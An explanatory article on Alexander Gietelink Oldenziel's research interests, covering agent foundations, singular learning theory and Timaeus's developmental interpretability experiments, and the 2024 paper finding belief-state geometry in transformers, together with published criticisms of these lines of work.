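# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's work on singular learning theory, computational mechanics and agency

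## Before 2023: Agent foundations and the questions that led to the program

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel is a Dutch researcher and organizer in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. He works on the mathematical side of the field and has ties to Timaeus, a research nonprofit, and to Iliad, which runs conferences and courses for mathematically inclined alignment researchers. By his own account, most of his writing is in two "shortforms", running threads of brief notes on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers publish and argue.

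Gietelink Oldenziel has joined and promoted research in three fields. Agent foundations concerns what makes something an agent, a thing that has goals and acts on them. Singular learning theory addresses why training produces one neural network rather than another that fits the data equally well. Computational mechanics addresses what a system must represent internally to predict well. His early notes are mostly about agents.

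### Training, loss and the alignment problem

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large networks have billions of them. Developers choose a measure of error on example data, called the loss, and a training algorithm changes the parameters in small steps that tend to lower the loss.

For example, suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and its output for an input x is a·b·x. The only training example is x = 1, with the right answer 2. The loss is the squared error, (2 − ab)². At a = b = 1, the loss is 1 and its slope in each parameter is −2, so a downhill step of 0.1 times the slope moves both parameters to 1.2. The output is now 1.44 and the loss is about 0.31. Further steps bring ab close to 2. Every pair whose product is 2, such as a = 4 and b = 0.5, gives zero loss and computes the same function.

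Another ambiguity, which matters more for safety, is that functions with zero loss on the examples can behave differently on other inputs. If the examples are x = 0 with answer 0 and x = 1 with answer 1, the functions x and x² both fit perfectly, but at x = 2 the first gives 2 and the second gives 4.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth bases his case for theory on this gap. *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from a deliberately naive plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to bring about the good ones. The plan can fail in two ways, and in both the results look fine at first. People sometimes label bad outcomes "good", so training favors whatever looks good to them. Even if the labels are perfect, a strategy that earned good labels in training may no longer lead to good outcomes in new circumstances. Wentworth compares this second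 failure to human evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced people who use condoms.

On this account, optimization pressure turns a small mismatch into a large one. Wentworth retells the story of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny useless nails when planners counted nails, and huge useless ones when they weighed them. This is Goodhart's law, which says that a stand-in for what one wants stops being a good stand-in once someone optimizes for it. Wentworth denies that the law is inescapable and gives a counterexample from engineering. An engineer who wants a device to leak no secrets by radio might require zero correlation between the radio signal and the signals inside. That requirement is too weak, because if the inner signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance and the radio signal is its square, the correlation is zero but an eavesdropper still learns whether the inner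 signal was 0. If the engineer instead requires zero mutual information, a measure of everything one signal reveals about another, even a clever eavesdropper learns nothing about the inner signals from the radio signal. Wentworth calls a definition that holds up under optimization pressure a "True Name", and wants such definitions for goals, optimization and other parts of agency.

### What agent foundations studies

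Agent foundations is the search for such definitions. One of its questions is what would make a physical system count as pursuing a goal. A ball released on a hillside ends up in the valley, and so does a hiker who wants to get to the village there. The hiker can get there from many starting points and in spite of obstacles. Reaching the same place from many starting points does not seem to be enough to count as pursuing a goal, because a ball in a smooth bowl also reaches the bottom from every starting point, and most people would not say that it wants to.

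Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where agent foundations began, proposed a way to measure this in his essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. His method ranks all possible outcomes by preference, counts those at least as good as the one that occurred, and divides by the total. The base-two logarithm of the inverse of that fraction is the optimization power in bits. If only one in a million outcomes is at least as good, the score is about 20 bits. But the score depends on the ranking. The ball also scores well if states are ranked by height, and any outcome comes first under some ranking. The number therefore measures how well a system hit a target only after someone has specified the target. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) was still comparing candidate measures, with the aim of doing for optimization what Claude Shannon had done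 for information.

A second difficulty is that the standard theory describes the wrong kind of agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. Their contrasting example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about the world outside it. *Embedded Agency* calls such agents "dualistic". They have to be larger than their environment, and they tend not to reason about themselves. A warehouse robot, by contrast, is one of the objects in the warehouse. Its memory is far too small to hold a full model of the place, and a falling crate can damage the circuits it reasons with. Agent foundations has no settled theory of rational belief and action for an agent in that position.

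### His early notes

Gietelink Oldenziel's early comments are undated, but the list of them seems to run from newest to oldest, and those discussed here appear below his remarks on singular learning theory, so they are probably earlier. In one, he described himself as "strongly on the Agent Foundations train" and was puzzled that so little of the work went on outside MIRI. He wrote that people kept hearing that money was nearly limitless, yet outsiders found it very hard to engage with the material anywhere but on LessWrong. He recalled a breakout session at an effective altruism conference, with about a dozen tables for different AI safety topics. To his dismay, almost every table was full. A reader who replied took his point to be that few people had wanted to discuss agent foundations.

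He also guessed at causes on MIRI's side, including a somewhat anti-academic atmosphere, a belief that it already had the smartest people, and a lack of organizational energy. He asked for someone from MIRI to comment. He knew a number of people who were interested in the field but could find no way to contribute, which he saw as a waste of talent. However, he agreed that theoretical insight into agency and intelligence could well make AI more capable, which worried him. He had at one point considered strict secrecy but mostly decided against it.

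His notes on imprecise probability relate to the question of how an agent can reason about a world too large for it to consider whole. The Alignment Forum's page on *agent foundations* includes this question and mentions new theories of imprecise probability as one possible answer. Imprecise probability represents belief with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* likens the set to a committee in which each member holds one opinion. In Gietelink Oldenziel's note *Imprecise Probability I*, the set is convex and closed, so it includes every mixture of its members and its own boundary. An event A then has a lower probability, the minimum over the set, and an upper probability, the maximum. If the distributions give A probabilities from 30% to 60%, a cautious trader would pay at most 30 cents for a ticket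 worth a dollar if A happens, and would sell one for no less than 60 cents.

The note's thesis is that the gap between those prices, the bid-ask spread, measures how adversarial a situation is. For instance, the spread on a company's stock widens before it reports earnings, because dealers expect to trade with people who know more than they do. In a related comment, he pointed out that two definitions of a concept can agree for ordinary probability but differ for sets of distributions. His example was the distinction between aleatoric uncertainty (chance in the world) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance).

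He applied the idea to a known oddity in forecasting. People tend to predict an event sooner when asked for the year in which it will become 10%, 50% or 90% likely than when asked how likely it is within 10, 20 or 50 years. Someone might hold two distributions for the arrival of advanced AI, a fast one that reaches 50% in ten years and a slow one that gives only 10% by then. They would answer "ten years" to the first question if they gave the earliest date at which either distribution reaches 50%, and "10%" to the second, for ten years, if they gave the probability that both distributions guarantee. The answers seem inconsistent, but both may follow from one imprecise belief. Gietelink Oldenziel added that this does not prove the explanation is correct. The account also assumes that the wording of a question switches people between the two readings, and the note offers no separate evidence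 that it does.

Two further comments are about evolution. One discussed how to measure the optimizing power of evolution-like processes in information-theoretic terms. It was prompted by intelligent-design advocates' argument that random processes could never have produced the complexity of living things. He listed the usual counterarguments, e.g. that simple rules can generate very complicated patterns, and that intuitions about spaces with few dimensions mislead people about evolutionary landscapes with very many. Randomly guessing one particular string of 100 binary digits takes around 10³⁰ tries, but a process that flips one digit at a time and keeps each flip that helps needs about 100, provided that every correct digit brings some benefit on its own. How much selection can achieve therefore depends heavily on the shape of the landscape.

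In the other comment, Gietelink Oldenziel noted that evolution selected for reproductive fitness through proxies such as being well fed and having social status, yet humans became able to go to the moon. He found this somewhat surprising, and took it to suggest that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion rather than a bundle of specific abilities. He specified that he meant the generalization of capability, whereas Wentworth uses evolution to illustrate the misalignment of goals. The argument has some force, since nothing in the ancestral environment selected for building rockets. However, it relies on a single lineage, and much of what took people to the moon was knowledge accumulated and written down over many generations. The comment also does not define general intelligence, and at most gives a reason to expect that there is a coherent concept to define.

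### Idealized agents and trained networks

The main doubt about agent foundations is that it may have little relevance to the systems companies train. This doubt is old, and funders have shared it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned reviews of five of MIRI's best results from 2015 and 2016, all in agent foundations, and then gave the institute $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research.

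In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025), who works in the field, defends working without experiments. He cannot think of an experiment that would help him. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, and in his judgment the models of 2025 did not show the phenomenon he studies. He cites Alan Turing as a precedent. Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without running experiments, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

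In a long reply, one reader disputes both parts of this argument. The reader argues that humans and current AI models are both partly agentic and available for study, and that anyone can test the models cheaply and repeatedly. If a theory of agency fits neither, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous system. The reader also responds to the Turing example, saying that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalizes neatly. Another reader answered with a list of concepts that came largely from thinking, including relativity and information theory, and the critic replied that those ideas became established only when experimenters tested them. The critic is right that a theory of agents should apply to some degree to humans and chatbots. Altair's precedent shows that a theory can come before the machine, but not that agency resembles computation.

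Gietelink Oldenziel favored a wide field, though his own position is harder to pin down. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (2023), a written dialogue between him, Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott, defines agent foundations as conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behavior and alignment, a broader scope than MIRI's older style, which drew on decision theory and logic. In it he argued that much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over many years and look opaque from outside. He estimated, without giving data, that 90 to 95% of academic science is irrelevant or bad, and concluded that alignment should place many highly specific bets, as a venture capitalist does. In the comments, one reader described the field as the study of a strange world in which agents know their own source code and perfect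 predictors exist. Others objected that such assumptions do not define the field. One person replied that they resemble the frictionless surfaces with which courses in Newtonian mechanics begin, an idealization that reflects how immature the theory is and that a better theory would drop.

That reply remains a promise until someone connects the definitions to trained networks. Training selects a network's parameters for low loss, without anyone writing in a goal, and as the examples x and x² show, solutions with low loss can behave differently later. Wentworth hopes that a good definition of an optimizer would let researchers inspect a network for unwanted goals. To do so, they would also need to know which of the many low-loss solutions training tends to find, and how a network represents what it has learned about the world. The doubt about agent foundations is therefore a reason to want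 theories of learning and prediction as well.

That chain of reasoning is an inference from the work Gietelink Oldenziel later joined. He does not set it out in his early notes or present the three questions there as one program. His own claims are more limited. He says that agent foundations deserves far more people, that alignment should bet on many kinds of expertise, and, in a later comment, that classical learning theory is flawed. Classical theory predicts that large neural networks will overfit, meaning that they will memorize their examples and do badly on new ones, but he wrote that in practice they don't. He thinks singular learning theory is the correct way to understand why.

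## 2023: Singular learning theory and the founding of Timaeus

Gietelink Oldenziel had known singular learning theory (SLT) since at least 2021, when he presented the work of its founder, the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, in a set of slides titled *Singular Information Geometry*. One page is headed "Neural Networks are Singular!", and the slides end with the puzzle of why machine learning works so well with more parameters than it seems to need. Few people were working on SLT then. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who was applying it to neural networks, recalled in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that it had been "extremely niche".

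### The summit and Timaeus

SLT became a significant presence in AI alignment with a summit in Berkeley from June 19 to July 1, 2023. Lin's (2023) announcement, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, lists a week of tutorials, streamed from the Topos Institute, followed by a week of research talks. Jesse Hoogland, a physicist by training, was one of the organizers. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he had become interested in how AI systems develop during training while a scholar at MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors.

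*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, appeared on LessWrong on July 12 and set out the research agenda that came out of the summit. In October Timaeus announced itself as an organization that would pursue this agenda. Its core team was Hoogland as executive director, van Wingerden for operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel, then a doctoral student at University College London, for "Strategy & Outreach". Its first funding was a $142,000 grant through Manifund, a charitable funding platform. The announcement credits Murfet with establishing the research agenda, and *Embryology of AI*, a later episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, calls Hoogland and Murfet the founders.

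Gietelink Oldenziel helped write the agenda and start Timaeus, but the main experiments described below are his colleagues' work. In 2026, Timaeus's leaders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form Resolution, a larger nonprofit first called Sequent. Resolution does not list him on its founding team. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to a post on Murfet's forum page.

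### Why neural networks are singular

Much of classical statistics assumes that any change in a model's parameters changes its predictions. Statisticians call a model regular if this assumption holds and singular if it doesn't. The small network a·b·x from the previous section is singular, because every pair of values for a and b whose product is 2 gives the same function.

The 2021 slides use a similar network, a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through the origin. Suppose that the right output is always 0. The network is then perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect solutions form two crossing lines on a graph of a against b. At the crossing, either parameter can change without causing errors, though not both at once, while elsewhere on the lines only one can.

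Some of this freedom exists at every solution, so it does little to distinguish one from another. In a·b·x, for example, one can always double a and halve b. Murfet explained on AXRP that SLT becomes interesting because different kinds of solution have different amounts and kinds of freedom, or "degeneracy".

### The learning coefficient

SLT measures this freedom with the learning coefficient, λ. Near a given solution, consider the set of parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so it shrinks more slowly when λ is lower.

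If a model has a single parameter w and its loss is w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε falls from 1 to 0.0001, the first interval shrinks from 2 to 0.02, but the second shrinks only to 0.2, because w⁴ is much flatter near its minimum.

Each parameter that contributes its own squared term to the loss adds 1/2 to λ, and a parameter that has no effect adds nothing. In Murfet's example, the loss has ten parameters but is a sum of only eight squares, so λ is 4 instead of 5. A regular model with d parameters always has λ = d/2, and singular models have less. One can also read λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a good enough parameter setting each time ε is halved, because halving ε divides the volume by 2 to the power λ.

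Watanabe proved that λ also governs error on new data, at least for an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible parameter setting and updates them all on the evidence. After a large number n of samples, the learner's average error exceeds the best possible by about λ/n. A regular model with a million parameters would have a λ of 500,000. A network of the same size with a λ of 5,000 would need only a hundredth as much data to reach the same excess error. This result is the mathematical basis for Gietelink Oldenziel's view that SLT is the right way to understand why large networks do not overfit.

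### Free energy and phase transitions

A Bayesian learner has to divide its probability between regions of parameter space. Each parameter setting starts with some prior probability, and n samples multiply it by about e^(−nL), where L is its average loss per sample. Consider the region around one solution. Settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n lose nearly all their weight relative to it, while those within about 1/n keep most of theirs. By the definition of λ, the volume of the settings that keep their weight is roughly (1/n)^λ, so the region's total weight is about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

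F ≈ nL + λ log n

Lower free energy means more weight. The first term penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes complexity. Watanabe's full theorem has further terms, which grow more slowly with n or stay bounded.

Because n grows faster than log n, accuracy matters more as data accumulate. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 3. The complex solution gains 0.01n for accuracy and loses 3 log n for complexity. These are equal when n / log n = 300, which is at about 2,300 samples using natural logarithms. At 1,000 samples the odds are about 45,000 to 1 in favor of the simple solution, and at 5,000 they are about 40 billion to 1 in favor of the complex one. The terms left out of the approximation would move the crossing point somewhat.

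In SLT, this sudden shift of probability from one kind of solution to another is a phase transition. In a regular model, the learner's probability only narrows around a single answer.

### Developmental interpretability

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* proposes to look for such transitions in real training. Mechanistic interpretability, an older field, mostly studies how a finished network computes its answers, while developmental interpretability studies how the network's structure forms during training. Its central conjecture is that most of the sudden changes people see during training are phase transitions in SLT's sense.

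If so, researchers could learn when a new structure appears and in which parameters, and might even stop training before a dangerous capability forms. Wentworth made a stronger case for this focus in a comment on the agenda, arguing that people can see where a network is heading while it changes gradually, but that their extrapolations fail when it changes suddenly.

The agenda also lists four ways it could fail. Important structures might mostly form gradually, transitions might be too frequent to sort through, individual transitions might involve nearly the whole network, or understanding the structures that form might not be enough to understand the final model.

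To test any of this, researchers need to measure λ in networks too complicated for exact calculation. They start from the current parameters and take many small random steps, with one pull toward low loss and another toward the starting point. They then average the rise in loss and multiply it by the number that sets the strength of the pull toward low loss. Why this works is easiest to see with one parameter. If that number is 1,000, random steps raise the loss by an average of 1/2,000 in a w² valley and 1/4,000 in a w⁴ valley. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 1/2 and 1/4, the correct values of λ.

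### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported the main early test in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One, with about 3 million parameters, learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other, with about 50,000, solved artificial regression problems. Each input contained pairs of x and y that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the network had to predict the next y. The rule changed between inputs, so the network had to infer it from the examples in each one, which is called in-context learning.

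The team estimated λ throughout training and drew a boundary wherever its curve briefly leveled off. This divided each network's training into five stages. The team then looked for changes in what the networks did and how they did it.

| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 0–900: predicts from the current token alone | Steps 0–1,000: gives the best answer that ignores the examples, which is 0 |
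| 2 | To 6,500: learns common short phrases and uses word position | To 40,000: acquires in-context learning |
| 3 | To 8,500: first half of the induction circuit starts to form; λ falls | To 126,000: many weights in the final layers shrink to zero; λ falls |
| 4 | To 17,000: induction circuit complete | To 320,000: the shrinkage spreads to earlier layers; λ falls |
| 5 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

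The induction circuit lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. If "Timaeus" followed "Plato's" once, the circuit raises the probability of "Timaeus" after the next "Plato's". The circuit uses two sets of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. The first set copies information from the previous token, and the second uses that information to find the earlier match.

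Four of the five stages in each network thus coincided with changes that the team could interpret, and runs from other random starting points had similar stages. In the regression model, standard measures of the loss's curvature did not show clear boundaries. This is good evidence that λ reflects something real about training. But the team searched for changes after drawing the boundaries and had many possible measures to choose from, and the experiment does not show that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure. The paper's title now has "and" in place of "Drives". The stages in which λ falls are also hard to explain with the theory. In the standard phase transition λ rises, as in the example above. A fall in λ at constant loss would lower the free energy too, but the team calls a full account of these stages an open problem.

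### Larger models

The networks in that experiment were tiny next to commercial ones. In the AXRP interview, Murfet said that estimates of λ had proved accurate for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. These networks are chains of matrix multiplications, simple enough that mathematicians know the true λ. Nobody knew the true λ for language models, and he thought the estimates for them were probably wrong in absolute terms, though he trusted changes in the estimates more. The following year, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues adapted the method to single attention heads in a two-layer transformer and tracked the heads as they specialized (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2025).

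*Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports Timaeus's largest language-model result, on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* credits the paper to Einar Urdshals, Edmund Lau, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Murfet. It connects λ with how far one can compress a network. The connection follows from the definition of λ, because if many nearby parameter settings work almost as well, one can store the parameters less precisely with little loss in performance.

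Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give its size in the related-work survey of *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, where they also mention work on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. These computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, also ran an independent test. They took a Pythia model with a billion parameters and a task with a known solution, closing nested brackets in the right order. They first interfered with parts of the network to find the circuit that does this. Then they measured the geometry of the loss around each of the model's 144 components at 154 points in training.

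The two descriptions agreed in part. When a component came to matter more or less for the task, the curvature of the loss around it tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, and curvature is an older and simpler quantity than λ. A measure closer to λ tracked causal changes across the components in general, but not the further growth of components already in the circuit. Ji and colleagues also found that in the usual method of estimating λ, the random steps at standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. Estimates of λ for large models may therefore describe a much wider area than the one immediately around the trained network.

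### Skalse's objection

The best-known criticism, Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), appeared within a month of Timaeus's launch. Skalse, who had attended the summit and had earlier worked on generalization in neural networks, denied that SLT explains why these networks generalize. A polynomial with 500,000 adjustable coefficients, fitted to 50,000 data points, should predict new data poorly, but a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, predicts new images well. Skalse argues that the network must favor simple functions, and that a low λ does not guarantee simplicity.

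Skalse's counterexample is a machine that learns polynomials up to x⁴ and has 15 parameters. One parameter sets the constant term, the product of two others sets the coefficient of x, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. Many functions fit it, including x and x⁴. According to Skalse, λ is lowest for x⁴ because five numbers can vary in many ways without changing their product, so the machine will favor a needlessly complicated function. SLT's assumptions all hold for this machine, so they cannot by themselves imply good generalization. He says generalization depends on the map from parameters to functions, and that in neural networks far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones.

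Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ is calculated from that map, so SLT does not ignore it. He added that Watanabe's λ/n result does describe generalization, though for a Bayesian learner and not for networks as people usually train them. Murfet conceded more. He was not sure which function in the example had the lower λ, but agreed that one could build a machine that behaves as Skalse describes. He thought SLT comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all, but called the existing results "far from resolving" the question of why neural networks in particular generalize on the data people actually give them. He also accepted that some popular writing about SLT had given readers the wrong impression. Skalse answered that the question about neural networks was exactly his point.

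SLT explains how a large network could avoid overfitting, but not yet why λ should be low for real networks and real data. Gietelink Oldenziel's claim about overfitting requires both explanations. Murfet thought the theory's value for the time being lay in understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge in them, and Skalse agreed that it could probably help there.

### Vaintrob's objection

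Dmitry Vaintrob, who has measured λ in networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic), raises a different objection, that Watanabe's formulas are exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. He argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that in the worst case the number of samples needed grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. If it doubled with each parameter, a network with 100 parameters would need about 10³⁰ samples.

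He also points out that exact degeneracy is fragile. Adding a tiny term, 0.0001w², to the loss w⁴ strictly speaking changes λ from 1/4 to 1/2, because the added term is larger very close to zero. But this shows only when the excess loss is around one hundred-millionth or less. With far fewer than 100 million samples, the valley behaves as though λ were still 1/4. The exact theorem gives 1/2, but the useful value here is the one that applies at realistic amounts of data.

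Vaintrob admits that worst cases often do not arise in practice, so he also gives examples. For modular addition, a theory that treats the neurons as a large random population predicts the free energy correctly without relying on the neighborhood of any single degenerate solution. In large weight matrices, the strengths of the components tail off smoothly, without the clean gap between zero and nonzero that SLT's formula needs. He still admires Timaeus's experiments. He thinks they measure quantities from statistical physics that are informative whether or not SLT's limit applies, and that their success does not confirm the limit.

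Murfet had responded similarly to Skalse's objection to infinite data. He wrote that experiments should determine whether the approximation is good enough, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in small models with relatively few samples. That is a fair defense of using the formula, but it does not answer Vaintrob's point about large networks.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

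Both objections assume that networks learn roughly as Bayesian learners do, which is itself uncertain. A Bayesian learner weighs every parameter setting at once. Gradient descent, the usual training method, follows a single path downhill and may never reach a better solution that lies far away. The agenda acknowledges this difficulty with an analogy from physics, where a single particle does not undergo a phase transition, but argues that the same loss landscape shapes both Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

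Skalse thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice, so he does not object on this ground. Murfet sees a wider gap between the two. The best evidence that they match comes from small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input), where both processes jump between the same kinds of solution. In the discussion under Timaeus's announcement, a member of the project wrote that Bayesian phase transitions in networks of realistic size were "not established yet", though he was fairly confident they exist.

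In her review of the agenda, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment theorist, listed this gap as one of two in SLT. The other is that SLT doesn't explain what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models. She suggested replacing ideal Bayesian inference, which no computer could carry out for a large network, with gradient descent or another practical algorithm, and looking for a geometric quantity that determines how long that algorithm takes to learn.

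## 2024: Computational mechanics and belief states inside transformers

Besides singular learning theory, Gietelink Oldenziel's main mathematical interest is computational mechanics, the study of what a good predictor must track. In 2024 he co-authored the experimental paper that introduced this theory to many alignment researchers.

### Causal states and epsilon-machines

Computational mechanics grew out of chaos theory. A chaotic system can follow exact laws and still become unpredictable after a while. The physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues wanted to know how well anyone could predict such a system and what they would need to remember. Paul Riechers, who did his doctorate in Crutchfield's group, explained the main principle to Filan (2024) in episode 36 of the podcast AXRP. A predictor should treat two pasts as one if they lead to the same expectations about the entire future.

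Suppose a machine prints fair coin flips as 1s and 0s, except that it always prints a 1 after a 0. A predictor needs to remember only the last symbol, because both symbols are equally likely after any 1. All pasts that end in 0 therefore form one causal state, and all pasts that end in 1 form another. These two states and the transitions between them make up the epsilon-machine of the process, the smallest model that predicts as well as any model that uses the entire past.

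### An observer's beliefs

In that example, the last symbol reveals the machine's state, but often an observer has to infer the state from uncertain evidence. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which Gietelink Oldenziel co-authored, uses the example of a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit.

An observer who knows these rules but not the starting point gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol observed is 0. The process always emits 0 at the first position, never at the second, and half the time at the third, so this 0 is twice as likely to have come from the first position as from the third. The observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the next symbol being 1 and 1/3 to it being 0. If the next symbol is 0, it must have come from the first position,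 so the observer is certain that a 1 follows.

A belief state is the observer's full set of probabilities at a given moment. In general, if b(i) is the belief that the process is in hidden state i, then after a symbol x the new belief in state j is

b′(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) · P(x, j | i)

where P(x, j | i) is the probability that state i emits x and moves to j. The observer then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

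| Seen so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Three rows of the table give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after it. That later symbol is 0 with probability 1/2 if the observer has seen nothing, with probability 1/4 after the sequence 1, 0, and with certainty after the sequence 0, 1. An observer who remembered only the next-symbol prediction would predict that symbol equally well but make avoidable mistakes on the one after it.

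This process has seven belief states. Four are temporary, and the observer never returns to them after working out the position. Each of the other three represents certainty about one position and corresponds to a causal state of the epsilon-machine.

The same reasoning suggests that a network trained only to predict the next symbol will learn about the more distant future too, because it may need information one symbol later that it would otherwise discard now. Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi proved a result in 2001 that implies this for an optimal network that carries a memory forward from step to step. Transformers can look back at earlier symbols instead, so the claim was only a hypothesis for them.

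### How the collaboration began

Adam Shai, the paper's first author, was a neuroscientist who trained rats on simple tasks. He had long admired computational mechanics without finding a way to use it. He told Filan that he met Gietelink Oldenziel at a rationality event around 2022, where they talked first about rats and then about whether the theory could apply to neural networks, which Shai doubted.

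Gietelink Oldenziel later wrote to Riechers out of the blue to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded "like a crazy person" and objected that the theory concerns states that change over time, while a transformer has no loop in which a state could change. But they kept talking, and Gietelink Oldenziel convinced him that something important does change as the network moves through a text. Riechers recalled that Gietelink Oldenziel had not quite explained why it was important, and that he saw the reason himself later. Shai contacted Sarah Marzen, another specialist in the theory, and the four began to work out how to apply it. On this account, Gietelink Oldenziel contributed mainly by introducing people and by his conviction that the theory mattered for AI safety.

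Shai published the first results in April 2024 in a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper. He also announced there that he and Riechers had funding for a new research organization, Simplex. Riechers had been about to take a job in Spain that would have led to tenure. In its early pitch on Manifund, Simplex proposed to stress-test the approach, create benchmarks for AI safety and develop a science of AI's cognitive abilities. By 2025 it had a grant from the Astera Institute, according to Mahalingam's *Understanding intelligence* (2025). Gietelink Oldenziel did not co-found Simplex and is not an author of the follow-up studies described below.

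### A fractal in the residual stream

The main experiment in the 2024 paper uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, one for each of the letters A, B and C. At every step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits its new state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075, so a letter is good but not conclusive evidence about the hidden state. After one A, an observer gives state A a probability of 85%. If a B follows, the probabilities become about 36% for A, 59% for B and 5% for C.

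Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle pulled toward that letter's corner. Repeating these maps produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. Perfect prediction therefore requires infinitely many belief states, even though three hidden states are enough to generate the data.

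Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from this process. The model had four layers with one attention head each and took at most ten letters as input. Its residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to, held 64 numbers. The team ran the model on every possible sequence, recorded the residual stream after the last layer, and calculated the correct belief state for each input. They then used linear regression to find fixed weights W and c for which b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the 64 activations and b the three probabilities.

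When the team plotted the result, the predicted fractal appeared. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, on probabilities from 0 to 1. Regression can find patterns that are not there, so the team ran several checks. The fractal was absent at the start of training and sharpened gradually. Regression weights fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the team kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point, the regression placed every input at the center of the triangle.

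### The stronger test

Mess3 has one weakness as a test. A linear formula converts its next-letter probabilities into belief states and back, so a network that represented only those probabilities would show the same fractal.

The paper's second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The team measured the distances between these states in the transformer's activations. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in those measurements, while distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31%. The activations therefore preserved distinctions that made no difference to the transformer's next prediction.

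The regression failed on each layer alone, including the last, and worked only on the activations of all layers together. The failure on the last layer makes sense, because the network uses that layer only to predict the next symbol, and later positions can no longer draw on it. But combining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier, so I put somewhat less weight on this result than on the comparison of distances.

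The theory implies that the information should be somewhere in the network, but not that a linear formula can extract it. Rick Goldstein, a participant in a hackathon on the subject, built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. The linear representation that results from ordinary training is therefore an empirical finding, and Shai told Filan that he had no good explanation for it.

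### Whether networks use their belief states

A network could contain information it never uses. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown only that belief states are present and had not looked for a mechanism that updates them.

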